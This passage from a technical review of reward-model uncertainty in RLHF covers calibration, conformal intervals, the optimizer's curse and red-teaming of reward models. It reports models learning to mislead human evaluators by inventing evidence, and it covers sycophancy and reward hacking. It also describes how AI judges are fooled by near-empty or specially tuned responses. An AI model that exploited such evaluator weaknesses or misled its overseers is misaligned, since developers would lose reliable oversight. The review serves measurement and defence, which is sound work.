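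In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind identified divisive pairs only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on MultiPref, and its accuracy at predicting preferences fell to 53%. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, scored 0.62. Its accuracy was 66%, about the same as a standard reward model's. A method that predicts how many annotators will give each rating scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These methods are good enough to help choose prompts for closer inspection, but they would miss many divisive ones.

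### Confidence intervals for mixed feedback

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for scores when some annotators are more reliable than others. They add a reliability factor s to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(s · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

An annotator with a large s nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, one with s = 0 guesses, and one with a negative s tends to pick the response with the lower reward. The method estimates each annotator's s from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. As with the Bayesian last layer, the interval for a response's score is narrower when the training comparisons contain more information about similar responses.

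In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. The model scored two film reviews 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the researchers declared a tie. For two answers about how to make a Bloody Mary, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so the first clearly scored higher.

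These intervals for differences are probably too wide. The calculation adds the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent, but both scores come from the same estimated parameters, so much of the error should cancel when they are subtracted.

Liu and colleagues also ran best-of-N using the lower end of each response's interval instead of its score. A separate gold reward model scored the selected responses higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the gains were mostly small. With plain best-of-128, for example, the average gold score rose from 244.3 to 249.7.

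The intervals cover uncertainty from unreliable annotators or too few comparisons. They rest on the assumptions that everyone shares one reward function and that this function is a weighted sum of known features. The model's reliability estimate was slightly lower for people who gave their religion as "other", but a difference in taste could have produced the same estimate. The intervals also do not cover mistakes that most annotators make in the same direction.

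### Errors that annotators share

Independent mistakes by annotators do little harm to a reward model's rankings, but shared mistakes can change which response ranks higher. If annotators prefer a response 80% of the time and a random 30% of the labels are reversed, the recorded share falls to 62%, still a majority for the same response. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

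Individual annotators often disagree about how much detail they want, as Zhang and colleagues found, but earlier research shows that annotators as a group tend to favour longer answers. People have also approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded, according to several studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

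*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) looked for this kind of bias in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, even after accounting for the others. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

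Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

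| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Some categories may be small, since the researchers required only a little over 100 pairs for each.

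The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so the gap may not be due only to the annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may choose the answer they like, while Community Alignment's emphasis on values may encourage a different kind of judgement. A developer could test this by giving two groups the same pairs but different instructions. This would reveal a bias that only one group has, but not one that both share.

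### Persuasive wrong answers

Optimization can make shared mistakes more common by favouring wrong answers that people find convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this with 35 evaluators on a reading task and 10 students on a programming task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes. In the programming task, the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

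The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
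|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought to try. Most evaluators got worse at judging correctness, so the result isn't due to a few careless people.

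A later replication casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable during training. The reward models were never given the passages, so the reward could depend only on how plausible the model's argument sounded. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

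They repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer language model, accuracy was again close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain in the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

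In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the replication, members of the original team say they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long source. That is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning usually has this effect. The human results still show that evaluators with the full passage can approve most of a model's wrong answers. Flattery caused a similar failure in a real product, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which did well with the users who tried it.

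Measuring agreement among the evaluators would not have exposed the problem. In the programming task, the flawed reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49, so a developer who used human judgement as the reference would have preferred the flawed reward to the true one.

Evaluators can agree with each other more as they become less accurate. Suppose that every wrong answer in the reading task with the general reward model was equally convincing and that evaluators judged independently. Two evaluators would then have agreed on about 50% of the wrong answers before training and 58% afterwards. If a wrong answer convinced everyone, all evaluators would agree on it and the noise correction would change nothing.

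Annotators who rarely disagree can therefore still share a large error. Wen and colleagues could measure this shared error only because they had a better reference. For the reading questions, they had answers from people without a time limit, and for the programming problems, they had an average of 34 tests each.

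## Calibrated probabilities and prediction intervals

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses implies a probability that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 implies 73%, and a gap of 3 implies 95%. If these probabilities were reliable, a developer could tell how often the rankings are wrong without collecting new labels. A prediction interval gives a range around a single score that should contain the true reward. Both can be accurate for base-policy responses and badly wrong for the responses that optimization selects.

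### Checking stated probabilities

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when the model gives the higher-scoring response an 80% probability of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response in 80% of such pairs. To check calibration, a developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

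The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average stated probability in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. This example has 1,000 pairs and three bins:

| Bin | Pairs | Stated probability | Ranked correctly | Stated probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 400 | 58% | 54% | 54% |
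| 65–85% | 300 | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| 85–100% | 300 | 95% | 80% | 81% |

The ECE is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.8 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 2 points on a sample of this size, because the observed shares vary by chance.

The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by a constant T. The developer picks the T that maximizes the probability of a set of held-out labels. Here the best T is close to 2, and it lowers the ECE to 1.2 points.

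Temperature scaling makes the reward model's predicted probabilities more accurate, but the model still overrates the same responses. Every ranking stays the same, so best-of-N selects the same responses as before. In KL-penalized training, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T.

Shen and colleagues point out that if a developer computes ECE on preference data using only the probability of the response that annotators chose, every recorded outcome is a win, and any probability above 50% counts as correct. They avoid this problem by entering each pair in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss. This gives the same ECE as using the probability of the higher-scoring response, as in the table.

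### Calibrated but uninformative

A scorer that gives every response the same score assigns every pair a 50% win probability. If each pair appears in both orders, half of the outcomes are wins, so the ECE is zero even though the scorer is useless for choosing between responses.

The Brier score makes this visible. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The scorer that always assigns 50% gets 0.25. The overconfident model in the table gets about 0.224 before temperature scaling and 0.215 afterwards, so it does better than the uninformative scorer despite its higher ECE.

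Calibration error can fall when the training data get worse. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the reward model's ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, although accuracy dropped slightly. Reversed labels pull a model's probabilities toward 50%. The original model was probably overconfident, and the noise happened to offset that.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes poor calibration partly to labels that record only which response won, which make a 51% preference look the same as a 99% preference. It recommends training with the Brier score on labels that include a degree of confidence, which developers can get by asking an AI judge how sure it is. The usual logarithmic loss also favours accurate probabilities when the labels include confidence, so the better labels probably matter more than the change of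 loss.

An AI judge's stated confidence may be too high. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models stated higher confidence in their answers after training on human preferences than before. Reward models may be one cause. The researchers took responses from the original RewardBench and compared two copies of each, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair.

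### How well calibrated current scorers are

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers often read such a score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that point. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know* by generating many continuations of each partial solution and counting how many were correct. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, of one process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after they recalibrated it. MATH500 and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, and AIME is much harder.

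| Model writing the solutions | MATH500 | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 → 9.4 | 23.6 → 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 → 8.6 | 35.5 → 9.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 → 8.6 | 50.8 → 6.9 |

Nearly all of the error on AIME came from overestimates. Park and colleagues say overestimation is worse for weak models and hard problems. The MATH500 results fit this description, but on AIME the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems of the three models. Its wrong solutions may look more convincing than a weak model's. If so, overestimation could get worse as a policy improves.

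To recalibrate the scorer, they retrained its output layer to predict a range of success rates, using solutions to 500 other problems. Temperature scaling did less well on AIME because it applies the same adjustment to every score, while the scorer overestimated some solutions much more than others. The drop in ECE to 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because that model solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems and a scorer could achieve a tiny ECE by always predicting almost no chance of success.

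Overestimates have a practical cost when the scores determine how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one correct solution is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 99%, the rule gives 7 attempts if p is 50% and 44 if p is 10%. With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B generated only about one solution per MATH500 problem under this rule, and its accuracy was 23%. With recalibrated scores, it generated about 41 per problem and its accuracy was 46%, close to the 48% it reached when it always generated 64.

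Calibration can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a reward model trained on helpfulness data to score 100 base-policy responses to each of ten prompts. They call a response's score calibrated if it equals the share of base-policy responses that the response beats. The scores were miscalibrated on most of the prompts, by varying amounts. The same score gap can therefore mean different things on different prompts. The test uses no human labels, so it doesn't show whether the reward model ranks responses correctly.

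Balashankar and colleagues then trained policies on this share instead of the raw score. This removes each prompt's arbitrary constant and limits the reward for an extreme score. Judged by a larger reward model on helpfulness and harmlessness, these policies won more often than those from competing methods at a similar KL divergence. But the responses keep the same ranking, so the apology in the boiled-egg example would still earn the highest reward.

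Another way to lower the ECE is to train the reward model to give probabilities directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. On the original RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7% for an untrained Qwen-2.5-32B judge and 10.6% for the ordinal model. The ordinal model's ECE fell to 5.2% when its training data also labelled responses as good, normal or bad. The researchers measured ECE on those same three categories rather than on preferences between responses, so the test closely matched the extra training.

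Most of this improvement seems to come from higher accuracy rather than more cautious probabilities. Accuracy at assigning the categories rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%. If all three models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 96%, 92% and 96%, so the last model was about as confident as the first but much more accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

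Even if a scorer's errors average zero, the highest score in a group tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can cause substantial disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate usually has a positive error, so it averages 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30.

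Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their example, the true values of three options were spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. They first calculated an expected disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. The disappointment is this large even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

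The same happens in best-of-N. In the earlier example with normal distributions and a correlation of 0.6, best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations but the true reward by only 1.06.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Let the score s be the true reward plus an independent error. If the true rewards are normal with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with mean 0 and variance v, then

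expected true reward = m + k(s − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + v)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the mean. A correlation of 0.6 gives k = 0.36. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.67 points, and best-of-16 raises the score by 2.94 points on average. Multiplying by 0.36 gives the correct expected gain in true reward, 1.06 points. Selecting the highest score adds no further bias, because under these assumptions one response's score contains no information about another's error.

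When k is the same for every response, shrinkage corrects the predicted rewards but doesn't change which response ranks highest. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. With m = 0 and τ² = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 2.4, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 1.0, so the response with the lower score has the higher expected reward.

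To apply the correction, the developer needs to know how much the true rewards vary and how large the errors are. With gold labels, the developer can estimate k as the slope of a line fitted to true rewards against scores. But ordinary responses largely determine that slope. In the egg example, the line fitted to all base-policy responses predicts a true reward of 7.6 for the clear answer and 8.5 for the apology, whose true reward is 0. To correct the apology's score, the developer would need to know that the reward model makes an unusually large error on apologies.

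### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range for the true reward without assuming that errors are normal. The most common version, called split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect gold ratings for n responses that were not used to train the reward model, on the same scale as its scores.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between score and gold rating for each response.
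3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. Call it q.
4. For a new response with score s, report the interval from s − q to s + q.

With 99 ratings and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 points, every interval is the score plus or minus 1.8.

The interval contains the gold rating with probability at least 1 − α if the new response and the n rated ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new response's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. With n = 99, for example, it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100 errors. If no two errors are equal, the probability that the interval contains the gold rating is also at most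 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not needlessly wide.

This guarantee is an average over responses, so the intervals can be right for most responses but miss the true reward for every response of a rare kind. In the egg example, reward model P scores 99% of base-policy responses exactly right. The 90th smallest of 99 errors is therefore almost certainly zero, and the interval is the score itself. For the apology, that interval is 9 when the true reward is 0. Best-of-100 returns the apology 63% of the time, so coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true reward, drops from 99% under the base policy to 37%.

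### Intervals for AI judges and reward models

Intervals for AI judges are often wide even before any optimization. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini at a target coverage of 90%, using one of these methods that lets the interval width vary from response to response.

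| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 1.15 | 94% |
| Summaries: relevance | 2.09 | 91% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.87 | 93% |
| Reasoning on GSM8K | 3.53 | 96% |

The scale is 4 points wide, so the GSM8K interval rules out very little. Other methods gave narrower intervals but often fell short of the target coverage on the reasoning tasks, where one covered only 69% to 79% of the true ratings. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the cause was too few calibration examples, about 100 per task. But the conformal guarantee holds on average for any number of calibration examples, so a shortfall this large suggests that the implementation violated one of the guarantee's conditions.

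They also found that the midpoint of the interval was often a better estimate than the judge's own rating. When GPT-4o mini judged the fluency of summaries, the midpoint had a mean squared error of 0.44, compared with 3.41 for a probability-weighted average of the judge's possible ratings. The rank correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33, so the midpoint corrected ratings that were too low or too high overall but would hardly help a developer pick the best response.

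*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes modifying GRPO to use interval widths during training. GRPO rewards a response for scoring above the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, while a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The wordy answer raises the group average to 9, so training discourages the concise one.

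To prevent this, they multiply each response's influence on training by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance measures real differences in quality within the group, and the noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval. If the signal variance is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%. The paper's formula for the noise variance divides the full width of the interval by a normal quantile, but for a normal distribution it should divide half the width. It therefore overstates the noise variance fourfold and makes the method more cautious than intended.

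The intervals helped identify reliable scores. On the half of the HelpSteer test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the mean squared error was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model on a random half. According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the authors trained no policies in the reported experiments and leave broader tests of training to future work. A response that the model overrates with low estimated uncertainty would also keep most of its influence.

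### How wide intervals become under optimization

Optimization breaks exchangeability because the selected responses come from a different distribution than the rated ones. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal prediction during training, bounds the resulting loss of coverage by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the paper's experiments, coverage stayed well above the minimum implied by this bound, even when the questions changed from school mathematics to much harder science. However, this change of subject did not test coverage under a search for responses that the reward model overrates.

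For best-of-N, the limit soon becomes useless as N grows. The total variation distance from the base policy is 0.25 for N = 2 and 0.78 for N = 16, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only 65% coverage for N = 2 and 12% for N = 16. A direct argument gives a slightly better guarantee. Best-of-N can return a response outside its interval only if at least one of the N draws is outside, so coverage is at least 0.9^N, or 19% for N = 16.

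A developer can use this argument in reverse to choose the coverage of the original intervals. Guaranteeing 90% coverage after best-of-16 requires an original coverage of 0.9^(1/16), or about 99.3%. That requires at least 152 gold ratings, or at least 949 for best-of-100. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a more general approach, robust conformal prediction, which widens the intervals enough to maintain coverage under every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. If distance is measured by total variation, a 90% interval has to cover the whole scale once the distance reaches 0.1, and even best-of-2 exceeds that.

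If the developer knows exactly how the distribution will change, a weighted version that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019 can give narrower intervals. Each rated response gets a weight equal to its density ratio, which for best-of-N depends only on its rank. The method also weights the new response and treats its unknown error as infinite. The half-width q is the smallest error for which rated responses with errors up to q make up at least 90% of the total weight. If the new response makes up more than 10%, no finite q is large enough, so the interval covers the whole scale.

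Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured intervals after strong optimization, but we can calculate the widths for the normal example with r = 0.6. Scores and true rewards both have a standard deviation of 1, and each interval is centred on the score.

| N | Coverage of the original ±1.5 interval | Half-width needed for 90% coverage | Outputs whose interval covers the whole scale, with 1,000 ratings |
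|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 16 | 82% | 1.8 | 0% |
| 64 | 74% | 2.0 | under 1% |
| 256 | 66% | 2.2 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 2.3 | 89% |

The third column assumes unlimited ratings. Its values grow with N only because the score increasingly overstates the true reward, and they grow slowly because normally distributed errors have thin tails. If the developer first shrinks each score to 0.6 of its value, a half-width of 1.3 is enough at every N. The last column shows a more serious problem. With 1,000 ratings, the method usually can't give a finite interval at large N, because the highest-ranked responses carry too much weight.

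These whole-scale intervals are a useful warning. For the apology under best-of-100, the weighted method with 100 ratings gives an interval covering the whole scale, whereas the unweighted interval was exactly 9. But a rare response that deserved its high score would get the same interval, so the developer can't use the method to identify which high scores are wrong.

With reinforcement learning, the developer must also find the density ratios. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that calculating probabilities for whole sequences is generally infeasible, except for models such as those that generate text one token at a time. Language models generate text this way, so a developer can calculate the ratio for any response, but only once the optimized policy exists. The ratios can also be very large. If training made a response a million times as common, its 90% interval would cover the whole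 scale unless the developer had roughly nine million ratings.

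## Searching for responses that fool the reward model

A developer can also search directly for responses that the reward model rates highly but people would rate poorly. This search, often called adversarial testing or red-teaming, can find responses too rare to appear in a random sample.

### What a search can prove

One confirmed failure puts a lower limit on the worst-case error. If a tester writes the apology from the boiled-egg example by hand and the reward model scores it 9 points too high, the worst-case error is at least 9 points, however accurate the model is on a holdout. But the tester doesn't know how often the policy would apologize, so the failure doesn't show how much true reward the policy would lose under optimization.

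A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the developer knows the search's power, meaning how often it finds a flaw that exists. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward model has a certain kind of flaw. Finding nothing lowers that chance to only 44% if the search's power is 20%, but to 9% if its power is 90%.

A developer could test how well the search finds flaws by planting some in copies of the reward model, much as Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise, and counting how many it finds. This test would probably overestimate how well the search finds natural flaws, because planted ones may be easier to find.

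### Edits that leave quality unchanged

Some searches need no gold labels, because the tester knows in advance how the scores should compare. If two responses are equally good and their scores differ by 4 points, at least one score is wrong by 2 points or more.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reward models from the original RewardBench this way, using small changes that should preserve the meaning or at least keep the better response ahead. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reused the benchmark, counts 28 kinds of change, some of which imitate noise in everyday text. All the top models were brittle, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance. Some of the changes in score may have been justified, though, because language models wrote some of the edited versions and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

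A reward model can pass this test and still be badly wrong. If it gives every version of the apology a 9, rewording the apology won't show whether 9 is the right score.

Another approach is to test the reward model on answers with no content, which are wrong for any problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on ten near-empty responses, such as generic opening phrases. The judges accepted them up to 80% of the time on five reasoning benchmarks. According to a TechTalks news report, *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025), GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation in up to 35% of cases. One specialized grader accepted a blank answer to 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics dataset.

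The researchers repaired a judge by retraining it on additional examples. To make these, they cut solutions down to their openings and labelled them as wrong. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the near-empty answers. A 32-billion-parameter version was 95% and 87% accurate on two public benchmarks of ordinary answers, so it had not learned to reject everything.

### Auditing the features that raise the score

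A feature audit looks for properties that raise the score on average. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for 19 features. They then fitted the equation

score = constant for the prompt + sum of β × (1 if the response has the feature, 0 if not)

The prompt constant accounts for the arbitrary part of the score, and each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same. The comparison covered two small OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which was trained on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness added 2.09 points in the HH-RLHF model and subtracted 0.85 in the other. Eloquence added 0.81 points in the HH-RLHF model and 1.40 in the other.

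Eloquent answers may really be better, so a positive β isn't necessarily an error. A developer with gold ratings could fit the same equation to them and compare the two values of β. If eloquence added 0.81 points to the score but only 0.3 to the true reward, the reward model would overrate eloquence by about half a point.

Revel and colleagues could check the reward models only against the annotators' choices. The model trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with the human label on 26% of its pairs, but many of those labels may be wrong or arbitrary. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked the same way as the annotators, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the opposite way.

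The researchers also rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different style, which lowered the model's agreement with annotators from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds of a new ranking error rose by 13%. An audit like this can test only the features that someone listed, and the labels can depend on which language model assigns them.

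### Training a policy to find overrated responses

Reinforcement learning can search without a list of suspected flaws. In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a policy learns to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Its reward is

r₁ − λ · r₂

where r₁ is the score from the model under attack and r₂ the score from the second model. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the policy gains most by finding responses that the second model dislikes. To earn this reward, a response must also score higher with the first model than the base policy's average response to the same prompt.

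The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than an ordinary one but the human judges preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method.

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary over-training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
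| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

For ordinary over-training, the researchers optimized a policy against the reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. A developer who had tried only the two weaker methods would have greatly overestimated how robust these reward models were.

A success rate of 100% means that Adv-RM found an overrated response in every case tested, but such responses might be extremely rare when the base policy is sampled without the search. Each reward model had its own weakness: one overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model hardly worked on the others.

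The choice of judge can change the results a lot. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool AI judges too.

Like any ensemble, Adv-RM can also miss errors that its models share, because it gets little reward for a response that both models overrate. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the disagreement measure had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on responses from the search (−0.70). Large disagreements are therefore much more informative than small ones.

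### Detecting exploits by their form or internal traces

The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks whether a response owes its score to its format or its content. It scores five reformatted and five paraphrased versions of the response and calculates

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

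where each drop is the original score minus the average score of the changed versions. A G above 0.6 flags the response. In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary has drops of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35 and it passes. A repetitive summary full of bullet points has a format drop of 0.31, but paraphrasing raises its score by 0.12, which gives a G of 1.6.

The paper says G always lies between 0 and 1, but this example contradicts that. The mistake matters because if paraphrasing had raised the score by 0.4, G would have been negative and the response would have passed.

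*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. A "hacker" policy learns to earn high scores without being detected, and an "auditor" learns to detect exploits from the reward model's internal representation of each response. On 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the reward model gave exploits almost the same average score as genuine answers (0.89 and 0.91). The auditor gave exploits an average 21% probability of being genuine, compared with 89% for genuine answers, so the representation contained information that the score left out.

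*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which both the policy and the reward model fail. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request, then writes one harmful and one safe reply. The researchers check whether the policy complies with the request and whether the reward model gives harmful replies high scores. If both fail, reinforcement learning has no signal to correct the policy.

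| Method | Failures detected | False alarms | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues, all detectors combined | 75% | 6% of sound responses | Three human raters |
| Beigi and colleagues, auditor | 91–95% | 4–7% of genuine responses | Task metrics and GPT-4 labels |
| Liang and colleagues | Unknown; 63.5% of attempts found a failure | People disagreed with about 4% of "unsafe" labels | An AI judge, checked on 100 samples |

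These figures are not directly comparable because each study used its own failures and ground truth. The 75% comes from a table covering all 1,200 labelled cases. The paper's abstract gives 78.6%, which matches only the best of the eight combinations of task and judge.

The auditor's results also look weaker in another test in the same paper. Given one genuine response and one exploit, it rated the genuine one as more trustworthy only 82% of the time. The error rates in the table imply a rate of at least 85%, so the two results must come from different test sets.

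When exploits are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is low. In the data from Akter and colleagues, about 17% of responses were exploits, and about seven in ten of the detectors' flags were correct. If exploits made up 1% of responses, only about one in nine flags from the same detectors would be correct.

The stress test alone detected 76% of exploits that depended on format, but only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. Adding the other detectors raised the last three rates to between 71% and 75%. Most of the gain came from tracking how closely the judge's scores follow human scores during training, which a developer can't do before training starts.

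### From a found failure to its frequency

A developer who has found a failure can estimate how likely the policy is to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating, for each prompt, the probability that the model responds with a given behaviour. When the behaviour is producing one specific text, a developer can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even if it is far too small to measure by sampling.

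The method then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest probabilities. Let p(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

log(1/n) = a · s + b, where s = −log(−log p(n))

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest values in the sample.

Suppose a reward model overrates a particular stock apology, and the developer calculates the policy's probability of writing it in response to each of 1,000 prompts. The probability exceeds one in a million for one prompt in 100, and it exceeds one in 10,000 for one prompt in 1,000. Fitting the line to these two points gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. On this line, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time n grows tenfold.

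| Number of prompts, n | −log p | Probability on the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
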